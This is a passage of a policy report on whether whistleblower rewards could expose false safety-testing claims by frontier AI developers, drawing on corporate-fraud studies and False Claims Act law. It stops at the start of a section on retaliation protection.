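# Whistleblower rewards for exposing false AI safety claims

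## Why employees can catch false safety claims, and how a reward works

A whistleblower reward is money that a government pays to a person who reports wrongdoing, usually a percentage of what the wrongdoer pays. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) traces American rewards to a Civil War law against corrupt army suppliers. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress added rewards for people who bring information to financial regulators.

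The AI industry has no such scheme. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a good deal about how carefully they do it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025. A safety framework sets out how a developer will test for severe risks and limit them. The paper adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether the companies follow their frameworks. Some employees can tell, and a reward would be a way to get them to speak.

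### Output claims and process claims

Some safety claims concern what a model does. "Our model refuses to explain how to culture anthrax" is an output claim. Anyone with an account can test it by asking the model in a hundred different wordings, and can publish the answers.

Other claims are process claims, which describe what the company did. An example is "We finished the full dangerous-capability test before release." Such a test checks whether a model could help with, say, a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. The testing happens inside the company, and the model's answers don't show whether it was finished before release.

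This distinction has some exceptions. Outsiders cannot test an output claim about a model that the company uses only internally, and they can check a few process claims, such as a promise to publish a report. But they cannot see most tests, reviews and sign-offs.

Suppose the invented claim about the test is false because the run crashed after 120 of the 200 tasks and, with the launch date close, the team wrote up the results it had. Who could know that the test was never finished?

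The staff who ran a safety test know whether the company's claim about it is true, because they have the logs. Their managers know if the staff told them. Homewood and colleagues describe a gap in knowledge between the people who implement a safety framework and almost everyone else, including senior management, the board and employees on other projects. An executive who signs a false public statement may therefore sincerely believe it.

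An outside evaluator sees more than a customer and much less than an employee. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it remote access to the model and its raw reasoning, plus written answers to a list of key claims. METR could measure the model directly, but it depended on what OpenAI chose to share for much of what had happened inside the company. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up, and METR warned readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), on the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" likewise raised METR's confidence in its results. It is reasonable to give such answers some weight, but they are also process claims and can be false.

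Deeper audits could do better. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators have only the access ordinary users have, and proposed four levels of audit. At the second level, the auditor would sample the testing logs, interview staff and re-run some of the company's evaluations to check them against the company's description. That might well turn up the crashed run. But they expect audits at the two lower levels to catch honest mistakes more readily than deliberate deception, and they judged the two upper levels, which are meant to catch deception, not yet feasible.

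Few developers had promised anything close to this by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews of procedural compliance, and the technology company G42 to annual external audits against its framework. OpenAI had committed to outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not to an audit of whether it follows its framework. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has now given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much those auditors learn will depend on their access and on whether staff talk to them. Homewood and colleagues list employee self-censorship as one obstacle to a review, though they also cite evidence that people sometimes tell a reviewer what they kept from their bosses.

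A regulator starts from what the company discloses. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's frontier AI law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify. That power is most useful when someone knows where to look. Hashim and colleagues report that three federal bills would go further and create a regulator with its own programme of model evaluations. Even then, a government test in June would show what the model can do at that time, but not whether the company finished its own test in March.

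Users are in the worst position to catch a false claim about safety testing. If a model does something alarming, they may suspect that nobody tested for it, but a completed test can also miss things. If the model turns out to be harmless, nothing prompts anyone to ask whether the test was finished. Victims of ordinary fraud lose money and may eventually complain, but an unfinished safety test may leave no one with a grievance, so exposing it depends heavily on the few people who saw the logs.

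### Protection, secrecy and payment

Those people have good reasons to keep quiet, and governments have three main ways of making it easier to talk.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as bans on retaliation, meaning any punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or blacklisting. Their weakness is that the law usually acts after the employee has been punished, and the employee has to show that reporting was the reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this is hard to prove when the company gives another reason for a dismissal. Buccirossi and colleagues add that some punishments rarely reach court, such as a delayed promotion or job offers that stop coming.

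Keeping an employee's identity secret is meant to prevent the employer from punishing them. The employee might report through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. This helps less if only four people knew that the run had crashed, because the employer could more easily guess who reported it.

Payment compensates for the harm, perhaps more than fully, but does not prevent it. A legislature can offer any of these measures without the others. For example, Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the act, a bill before Congress, would give protection but no direct award.

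Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied these pressures in 30 cases between 1978 and 2020. Whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57–67% of the cases, and fear of it was a deterrent in over 40%. Only 13% reported anonymously. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, while money played a part in 27%, even though it was rarely on offer. Beri and Baker drew their cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, all of whom got their information out, and they acknowledge that this probably explains the low figure for anonymity. It may also partly explain the high figure for moral motives, since such lists leave out people who cared less and said nothing.

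An award is the money that the government pays a whistleblower. It is a percentage of the award base, which is the fines, damages or settlement that the government collects. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays 10–30% of the sanctions in cases where these exceed $1 million.

The False Claims Act allows qui tam lawsuits, in which a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. A relator can proceed in court without waiting for an agency to act, whereas someone who tips off the SEC gets an award only if the SEC brings a case.

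### The decision to report

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker argued that a business will break the law when the profit outweighs the penalty, allowing for the chance of getting caught. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024), which makes an advocate's case for rewards, extends this reasoning to the person who might report the crime. In its simplest form, a person reports when

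p × s × F + m > C

Here p is the chance that the report leads to a sanction, s is the award share and F is the sanction. The moral satisfaction of reporting is m, roughly the sum the person would give up to see the false claim exposed. C is the expected cost to career, pay and legal safety.

In an invented example of an ordinary fraud, p is 0.1, s is 0.2 and F is $50 million, so the expected award is $1 million. If m is worth $100,000 and C is $800,000, the left side is $1.1 million, which exceeds C, so the employee reports. A change in any one term can reverse that decision.

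| What changes | Expected award | m | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 | Reports |
| p falls to 0.05 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 | Stays silent |
| s falls to 0.1 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 | Stays silent |
| F falls to $5 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 | Stays silent |
| m falls to −$300,000 | $1,000,000 | −$300,000 | $800,000 | Stays silent |
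| C rises to $2 million | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | Stays silent |

The negative m represents someone who sees informing on colleagues as a betrayal. The $2 million cost is plausible in this industry. Sayidali and colleagues report that one OpenAI researcher put nearly that much equity at risk.

The rule somewhat overstates what a reward is worth to an employee. The employee in this example has a one in ten chance of $10 million, probably years later, and a nine in ten chance of nothing, while much of the cost comes early. A cautious person would value that gamble at well under $1 million, its average payout.

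A reward also changes the behaviour of only some employees. Anyone whose m is greater than C will report without a reward, and anyone for whom C exceeds m by more than the expected award will stay silent even if one is offered. We cannot tell from a sample of past whistleblowers how many of a given company's employees fall between these two groups.

Buccirossi and colleagues work with a fuller version of the rule. In their model the employee of a guilty company reports when

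(1 − q) × R − q × f − P > 0

where q is the chance that a court wrongly clears the company, R is the reward, P is the harm from retaliation, and f is the penalty for fabricating a report, which the employee suffers if the case fails. There is no moral term. The inequality cannot hold unless R is larger than P, so below some minimum reward nobody reports at all, however good the courts are. With invented values of $700,000 for P, $100,000 for f and 0.3 for q, the reward has to exceed about $1.04 million.

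The same calculation applies to an employee of an innocent company who is tempted to make a false report. If w is the chance that a court wrongly convicts, the employee gains from lying when w × R − (1 − w) × f − P is above zero. If w is 0.1 and the other figures stay the same, this happens once the reward passes $7.9 million. A reward between $1.04 million and $7.9 million therefore attracts true reports but no false ones. A heavier penalty for fabrication raises the upper limit, but few employees could pay a very large fine, so Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that the penalty must be criminal.

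Other work also finds that a larger reward is not always better. Givati's (2016) *A theory of whistleblower rewards* likewise models a personal cost and a risk of false reports, and finds that the best reward does not simply rise with the cost to the whistleblower. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* warns that an excessive reward can crowd out employees' other motives for reporting a problem internally first.

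The most awkward result for AI comes from a model described in Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, in which managers who fear very large rewards stop sharing information about defects with their staff. The study is purely theoretical and uses no company data. But an AI developer would be doing much the same thing if it split its testing among teams so that no single team could tell whether the whole test was complete. Fewer people could then contradict the developer's safety claim.

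### What a reward needs

An award is a share of a sanction, so the company must have broken a law for there to be one. False statements about safety are not always illegal. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a developer whose own evaluation shows that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this would be illegal. If it is not, p is zero and the other figures do not matter.

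Congress could protect an employee who reports a danger that no law forbids, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do so for dangers that are "substantial and specific". Rewarding that employee is harder, because the reward would be a percentage of a fine, and there is no fine if no law was broken. Princeton CITP observes that Congress typically grants awards only when it passes standards for a whole industry.

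The sanction also has to be large enough for a share of it to be an adequate reward. In an ordinary fraud, a court can count the money taken, but an unfinished test that harmed nobody leaves no such sum to count. Even with generous assumptions of a 50% chance of success and a 30% share, a $1 million fine would give an expected award of $150,000, compared with the $800,000 cost in the table.

Finally, some agency has to be able to judge the tip. Buccirossi and colleagues find that greater accuracy is the only improvement with no downside in their model. In the example above, cutting q to 0.1 and w to 0.05 widens the range of workable rewards to between about $0.79 million and $15.9 million. Poor judgments can make the whole scheme fail, either because tips succeed so rarely that nobody sends them, or because almost any tip succeeds. In the second case, employees report innocent companies as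 well as guilty ones, so a company gains less by behaving honestly.

To check AI safety claims, an agency needs staff who can read an evaluation log, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough of them. The wording of a claim can also make it hard to prove false. A company whose framework never defined a "full" test can argue that 120 tasks were enough. If the framework requires 200 tasks, the agency only has to decide whether the run reached task 200 before the release date. It does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous, which experts may dispute for years.

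## Who uncovers corporate fraud: the study of 216 American cases

The best evidence on who exposes a company's false statements comes from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) used lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 to trace how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Apart from the companies themselves, no group exposed more cases than employees, but employees exposed only about one in six of the cases that the companies did not disclose.

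### How the study worked

Dyck and his two fellow economists started from 2,171 class actions, in which shareholders jointly sue a company for misleading them. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so the list is unlikely to have missed a serious fraud at a big listed company. The bigger risk is that many of the suits have no merit. They therefore kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for under $3 million and a few special types, which left 230. They also dropped 14 in which the company could not have known at the time that its optimistic statement would turn out to be wrong, which left 216.

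Even the remaining 216 are only alleged frauds. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, and some may have been grossly negligent or mistaken.

For each case, the economists searched news archives, which returned about 800 articles on average, to find who had set off the events that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower. A research assistant and at least one of the economists coded each case separately, and the economists coded them all again a year later. As a check, they looked at share prices around the date they had picked for each revelation. Prices fell by an average of 20% over two days, so the dates were probably about right.

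Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reasons to hide their role. Dyck and colleagues therefore reassigned a case to them if bets against the company were far above their usual level in the three months before the revelation. That raised the short sellers' count from 5 to 22.

### Who found the frauds

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who revealed the other 152, according to Dyck and colleagues.

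| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Employees revealed 12% of the 216 frauds. The more familiar figure of 17% leaves out cases that companies disclosed themselves. An earlier draft of the study put the employees' share at 19%, and that number still circulates. The 17% rises to 19% in the 112 cases with the clearest evidence and hardly changes when larger frauds are given more weight. That weighting raises the media's share from 13% to 24%, presumably because a journalist gains more from exposing a famous company.

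Auditors and the SEC, whose jobs include detecting fraud, together found 26 cases, the same number as employees. Dyck and colleagues favour the explanation that information is easier for employees to get, since they learn about a fraud in the course of ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to go looking for it. They estimate that inside access makes a potential detector about 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who reveals a fraud, although this effect disappears when they give more weight to the larger cases.

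If anything, the count is too low for employees. If a newspaper got its story from an employee and hid that fact, the economists would have credited the newspaper, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out such cases.

### The health-care comparison

The study's health-care cases are the ones relevant to rewards. The government pays for much of what the industry sells, so a health-care company that commits fraud often defrauds the government. An employee who reveals the fraud may be able to bring a qui tam lawsuit and collect 15–30% of what the government recovers. Most employees in other industries had no such option during the years studied, which preceded the SEC's reward programme.

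Employees revealed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41%) and 19 of the other 135 (14%). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 200. Dyck and colleagues conclude that a strong monetary incentive leads people to report fraud.

The finding rests on only four or five extra cases, though, because employees would have revealed two or three of the 17 frauds if they had revealed them at the same rate as in other industries. With five cases instead of seven, the same statistical test would have given a p-value of about 0.1, which economists do not usually treat as a finding. The seven cases also seem not to have been entirely separate decisions, since the paper's list of named whistleblowers credits one executive, Donald McLendon, with the revelations at both Columbia/HCA and Olsten.

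The employee share may also be higher in health care because other people exposed fewer frauds there. Short sellers exposed none of the health-care frauds and 22 of the others. Leaving out their cases raises the employee share outside health care from 14% to 17%, so the lack of short-seller cases in health care explains only a little of the gap.

Dyck and colleagues tested three other explanations themselves:

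- **Rewards might attract baseless accusations.** The economists compared how many of the original lawsuits turned out to be frivolous, meaning that a judge dismissed them or they settled for under $3 million. Their counts give 13 of 30 in health care (43%) and 272 of 471 elsewhere (58%). The 2009 manuscript prints 37% for health care, which does not match those counts, but the comparison comes out the same way.
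- **People in regulated or sensitive industries might feel a stronger duty to speak.** Adding a measure of whether the company belonged to a regulated industry, such as banking, transport or electricity, did not shrink the health-care effect.
- **Health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees can see what executives do.** Employees did blow the whistle less often in industries with taller hierarchies. Allowing for this left the health-care effect slightly larger than before, at about 31 percentage points.

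The last two tests are useful, though limited to 17 cases. The first is much weaker than it looks because it counts shareholder suits, which law firms file after a share price falls. An employee's false tip to the government may never appear among them, so the test is little evidence on whether employees would fabricate reports to win a reward, the danger that Buccirossi and colleagues modelled.

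Other differences between the industries remain. Fraud against a public health programme often consists of false bills, which many ordinary employees handle. The whistleblower at Apria Healthcare, for example, was a branch manager. A scheme to inflate a company's reported profits might involve only a few people at head office. Doctors and nurses also have professional duties to patients, and an indicator for "regulated industry" captures these poorly because it treats a hospital and a railway alike.

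Even if the False Claims Act caused the whole gap, the money might not be the only reason. The act also lets employees bring a lawsuit themselves, and the prospect of a share of the recovery can persuade a lawyer to take the case. A reward without the right to sue might lead fewer people to come forward.

The comparison puts defence companies in the group without rewards, but they also sell to the government, so their employees could bring qui tam suits too. This flaw would tend to make the measured gap too small rather than too large.

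The comparison is decent evidence that the False Claims Act led health-care employees to report fraud, but weaker evidence that payment alone would do so elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues also report that a monetary incentive makes people in a position to detect a fraud 23 percentage points more likely to reveal it. But that estimate combines health-care employees with short sellers, so it does not independently confirm the health-care result. Later studies are better able to separate the effect of payment from other factors.

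The study provides less evidence about protection without payment. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened protection for employees of listed companies who report accounting fraud. Employees revealed 21 of 114 cases before the act (18%) and 5 of 38 after it (13%). The economists found no sign that protection had helped. However, auditors became much more active at the same time, which lowered everyone else's share. Without the auditors' cases, the employee share fell from 20% to 17%, a difference that could easily be noise because employees revealed only five cases in the later period.

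### What happened to the employees

Dyck and colleagues followed up 27 employee cases, one more than in their main count. In ten of them (37%), the employee stayed anonymous. The figure in the manuscript's introduction is 45%, but the list of cases does not support it.

Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 14 (82%) said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Beri and Baker found a lower rate, but the two studies define the harm differently. Some of the 14 may have lost their jobs for other reasons and spoken up afterwards. Five of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal, and the economists could not tell whether these employees had been dismissed for reporting fraud or had reported it in revenge for being dismissed.

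Three qui tam cases in the sample had led to awards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The money came slowly, and Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum and received the largest award, lost his job and moved between five towns over the next ten years.

Whistleblowers without a qui tam suit could earn little from their information. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, began betting against its shares but stopped when he realised this was illegal insider trading. He then offered his information to a short seller, a newspaper, the government and lawyers who were suing the company. Only the lawyers paid him anything, through a small consulting contract.

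The closest case to an AI employee's is probably that of George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities. Dyck and colleagues mention the company as one where an employee encountered management misconduct while trying to maintain operational safety standards. Galatis's colleagues turned hostile, and he left with a settlement of undisclosed size. He said he wouldn't blow the whistle if he had the choice again.

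Employees who kept quiet may well have expected worse consequences than those who decided to speak, so reporting probably harms employees more on average than these cases suggest. In about a third of the named cases, the employee may have felt pressure to report in order to limit their own legal liability. Weston Smith, a vice president who exposed the fraud at HealthSouth, still received a 27-month sentence.

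### How much fraud nobody finds

The 216 cases are all frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds go undetected.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron. When Enron's fraud emerged in late 2001, Andersen's other clients fell under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists and short sellers were looking for similar frauds.

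Suppose the same share π of Andersen's clients and of other companies had been committing fraud before the scandal. Let d be the chance that an ordinary company's fraud comes to light, and a the chance for a former Andersen client under the extra scrutiny. The rates of exposed fraud are π × d for ordinary companies and π × a for former Andersen clients. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown π and leaves d/a. Since a cannot exceed 1, d is no larger than this ratio. Hypothetically, if investigators exposed fraud at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, at most a third of frauds at ordinary companies would come to light.

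The real ratios ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took accounting enforcement action. The economists' best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). From this they calculate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If they were more dishonest, some of the extra fraud exposed among them came from a higher rate of fraud rather than closer scrutiny, and the method overstates how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. Earlier studies found no difference in the quality of accounts between Andersen's clients and similar companies, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Investigators surely missed some fraud among Andersen's clients too, which lowers the estimate.

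Together, the two papers suggest that employees exposed only roughly 4–6% of all frauds, since they revealed 12% of the frauds that came out, and a third to a half of all frauds came out. Yet Dyck and colleagues doubt that anyone can commit a corporate fraud without several employees knowing. Most people who could have reported a fraud evidently did not, though some of them were accomplices.

### Why fraud examiners report a higher figure

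People who argue for whistleblowing often cite a much higher employee share, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) surveyed investigators about the largest case they had recently worked on, covering 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips.

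That 55% is a share of tips, so multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all cases that employees revealed, about 24%, compared with 12% in the American study. The remaining gap comes largely from the kind of fraud. ACFE counts only fraud against the employer, such as a manager who steals stock or a clerk who pays invoices from a fake supplier. False financial statements appear in 6% of its cases. The median loss was $104,000, while the median case in the American study cost $34 million in fines and settlements.

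A company generally wants to know when somebody is stealing from it, so an employee can tell a supervisor. Among those who reported to a person instead of through a formal channel, 32% told a supervisor. When the company itself is deceiving outsiders, the supervisor may be involved. The two studies also count different events. ACFE counts a private report to a manager as a tip, whereas Dyck and colleagues looked for whoever first brought the fraud to public attention. If an employee warned the board and the board then told investors, Dyck and colleagues would normally credit the company.

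A developer that falsely says it finished a safety test is deceiving outsiders, so the American study is the closer comparison.

### What accounting fraud leaves behind

The American study covers a kind of falsehood that is easier to catch than a false safety claim. A company that invents revenue has to enter it in a ledger, and someone may eventually ask where the cash is. Outside auditors must also examine the accounts every year. Of the frauds that someone other than the company revealed, 58% involved a restatement (a correction to accounts already published) or a similar accounting correction.

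In cases without false accounts, some other event usually revealed the truth. The equipment maker Ascend Communications announced that it would soon ship a new modem and beat a competitor to market, despite strong signs, including from its supplier, that it could not. Any customer could notice when the modem failed to arrive on time.

When a developer skips the last 80 tasks of a 200-task safety test, nothing comparable has to happen afterward. The logs may survive, but no one has to reconcile them with a bank balance, and the model ships on schedule. A privately held company has no traded shares to fall in price. A listed company's shares may not move either, and without a sharp fall the case would probably not have been in the economists' sample.

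Analysts and short sellers revealed 43 of the 152 cases, in large part by studying financial reports and industry trends, which would seldom show whether a safety test was finished. Removing their cases raises the employee share from 17% to 24%, but the number of cases employees revealed stays the same. Employees might therefore reveal a larger share of the false safety claims that come to light than they did of the frauds, but a smaller share of false safety claims might come to light overall.

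## The False Claims Act: private lawsuits for a share of the recovery

The health-care employees in Dyck and colleagues' study could earn an award by suing as relators under the False Claims Act, which penalises people and companies that cheat the federal government out of money. The Act does not cover lies told only to the public, so a developer that falsely announces it has finished a safety test breaks this law only if the false claim helps it get or keep federal money.

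President Lincoln signed the Act in 1863, when contractors were defrauding the Union army (Baker 2026, *The Joker's Wild*). The original law gave a successful relator half of the recovery. In 1943 Congress cut that share steeply and barred suits based on information the government already had, and relators largely stopped suing. Amendments in 1986 brought them back by raising damages to three times the government's loss, guaranteeing most successful relators a minimum share, and protecting them from retaliation. Relators filed 31 suits in fiscal 1987 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*.

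### One lawsuit, step by step

Brook Jackson's lawsuit resembles one that an employee of an AI company might bring, because she disputed how a company had run its tests. Judge Don Willett recounts the lawsuit's history in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (2026).

Ventavia, a company that ran three of the sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Jackson as a regional director in September 2020. Within about two weeks, she came to believe that the sites were departing from the trial's protocol and breaking federal rules. She repeatedly told her supervisors and recommended that they pause enrolment. She then told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia dismissed her the same day for not being a "good fit".

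In January 2021 Jackson filed her complaint under seal, as every relator must. The court keeps a sealed complaint secret, and the relator sends it only to the government, along with the evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it. This lets the Justice Department investigate before the company learns of the lawsuit.

The department then decides whether to join the case. If it joins, its lawyers lead the case and the relator has a secondary role. Otherwise, the relator can continue alone, as Jackson did after the department declined her case and the court unsealed the complaint.

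She later rewrote the complaint to allege that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, and that the government had authorised and bought the vaccine because of those data. The department then stepped in to end the suit, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies with demands for evidence. The trial judge agreed, and Willett's court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. No court found that the vaccine data were false, and the case never reached trial.

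Judge Elizabeth Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, notes that under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *Polansky*, courts must grant such a request from the department in "all but the most exceptional cases". A relator can sue without the Justice Department's help but has little chance if the department opposes the suit.

Suits that survive end in a settlement or a trial, and the process can take many years. Relators sued the drug company Janssen in 2012, accusing it of paying kickbacks and promoting HIV drugs for unapproved uses. They won before a jury, with a judgment of $1.6 billion. Janssen appealed, and in August 2025 the Justice Department told the appeals court that the trial judge had made several legal errors, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds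 FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that the court heard the appeal in March 2026 and sent the parties to mediation.

The relator normally gets 15–25% of the recovery if the government joined the case and 25–30% if it did not. The share depends partly on how much the relator contributed. A judge can reduce it for a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of taking part in the fraud gets nothing. A relator who loses a clearly frivolous suit that the government did not join may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

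### Treble damages and penalties

The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation, and each false invoice can count as a separate violation. Trial judge Kathryn Mizelle put the maximum penalty at almost $28,000 per violation in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Fla. Med. Assocs., LLC* (2024).

Suppose a contractor sends 100 false invoices and the fraud costs the government $2 million. Tripling the loss gives $6 million, and penalties could add about $2.8 million, bringing the award base to $8.8 million. A relator with a 20% share would get $1.76 million, compared with $400,000 if the award base were only the loss. The employee in the first section's example valued exposing the fraud at $100,000 and expected to lose $800,000 by reporting it. A $400,000 award would not persuade that employee even if success were certain, but a $1.76 million award would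 if the chance of success were above about 40%.

Companies usually pay less than the maximum. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* mentions several settlements in which a company received a lower penalty or damages multiple for cooperating. The relator's lawyers also typically take a cut.

The government may lose very little money from an unfinished safety test, so triple damages may be small. A court can still impose penalties, but for 12 monthly invoices they would total at most about $336,000, and a whistleblower's 30% share would be roughly $100,000.

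### Recoveries and awards

The table, which uses the Justice Department's figures, separates suits that the government joined or otherwise pursued from those it declined.

| | Joined | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments, fiscal 1987–2024 | $50.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Relators' awards, fiscal 1987–2024 | $8.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Awards as a share of the total | 16.6% | 23.7% |
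| Settlements and judgments, fiscal 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Relators' awards, fiscal 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |
| Awards as a share of the total | 9.4% | 1.9% |

Up to 2024, suits that the Justice Department joined brought in 90% of the qui tam money. That could be because the department picks the strongest suits, or because its investigators and lawyers make a suit more likely to succeed. Probably both are true, but these totals don't show how much each matters. Relators sometimes win large sums without the department. In fiscal 2022, suits it declined to join brought in $1.2 billion, while those it joined brought in $0.8 billion.

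False Claims Act settlements and judgments reached a record of nearly $6.9 billion in fiscal 2025, including those in cases the government started itself. Over $5.7 billion of the total concerned health care. But the Justice Department counts a judgment when a court enters it and pays the relator only from money collected. According to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about $2.8 billion of the total came from three verdicts that were still on appeal. The Janssen judgment alone made up most of the total for cases the government declined to join, which is why relators' awards in those cases look so small.

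Since the 1986 amendments, relators have filed 18,253 suits and received just under $10 billion, or about $546,000 per suit filed. This average is a crude estimate of what a relator can expect before paying lawyers, and it is somewhat too low because many recent suits are still open. The amounts also vary widely, with a few enormous awards and many suits that paid nothing. The average is less than the $800,000 cost in the earlier example, so a highly paid employee with a typical case might reasonably decide that suing is not worth the cost.

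A relator need not be an insider, so the record number of suits does not prove that more employees are coming forward. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from a group that supports relators, says the Justice Department seems to attribute the growth to "data miners", who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. About 70% of the increase over 2024 came from suits outside health care and defence. Data mining might reveal that a company claimed the same loan twice, but it is unlikely to reveal that a safety test crashed on a company's own servers.

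Baker points out that nearly all American reward programmes make whistleblowers wait for payment until the case is over, which often takes years. The exception is a scheme the Justice Department announced in October 2026, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip has led to criminal charges. It currently gives priority to fraud in areas like hospices and day care. Payments that small might attract someone with little to lose, but they would be very small compared with the equity an AI researcher could forfeit.

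### What the relator has to prove

The relator first has to show that the company made a false claim for payment or a false statement connected with one. A bill can be false even if the price and quantity are right. Mizelle gives the example of a manufacturer that is liable for knowingly supplying goods that don't meet the contract, even though it believes they are just as good. By the same reasoning, a developer whose contract required a test could not excuse skipping it by saying that the model was safe anyway. A vaguely worded contract would make falsity harder to prove, just as a vague safety framework would.

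The company must also have known that the claim was false. Deliberately avoiding the truth or recklessly disregarding it counts as knowledge, and the relator does not have to prove an intent to defraud. An executive who honestly relied on a mistaken test report would probably not have the required knowledge, but one who had heard that the test run crashed and chose not to ask about it before signing might have it.

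Materiality, the test of whether the falsehood mattered enough to the government's decision to pay, is often the hardest part. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts mental health clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, for treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications and supervision. A teenage patient died, and her parents sued. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false because it leaves out such a breach, but only if the breach was material.

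The Court called this a demanding standard. Labelling the requirement a condition of payment in the contract helps show that a breach is material, but neither that label nor the government's right to refuse payment is enough. Judges also look at how the government responds to breaches. A breach is probably material if the government regularly refuses to pay over similar ones. If the government knew about the breach and paid in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that it was not material. An agency would therefore seriously weaken the employee's case if it kept paying for the model after hearing about an unfinished safety test.

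Finally, the Act restricts suits built on public information. A court must generally dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, a federal report or certain federal hearings, unless the government objects to the dismissal. The suit can also proceed if the person bringing it is an "original source", meaning someone who either told the government before the allegations became public, or has independent knowledge that adds something material to them and gave it to the government before suing. An employee who goes to a newspaper first may still qualify, but going to the government first would have avoided the risk of dismissal on this ground.

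The first person to sue also blocks similar suits by colleagues while that case is pending. If four people know that the run crashed, each has a reason to sue before the others.

### Protection against retaliation

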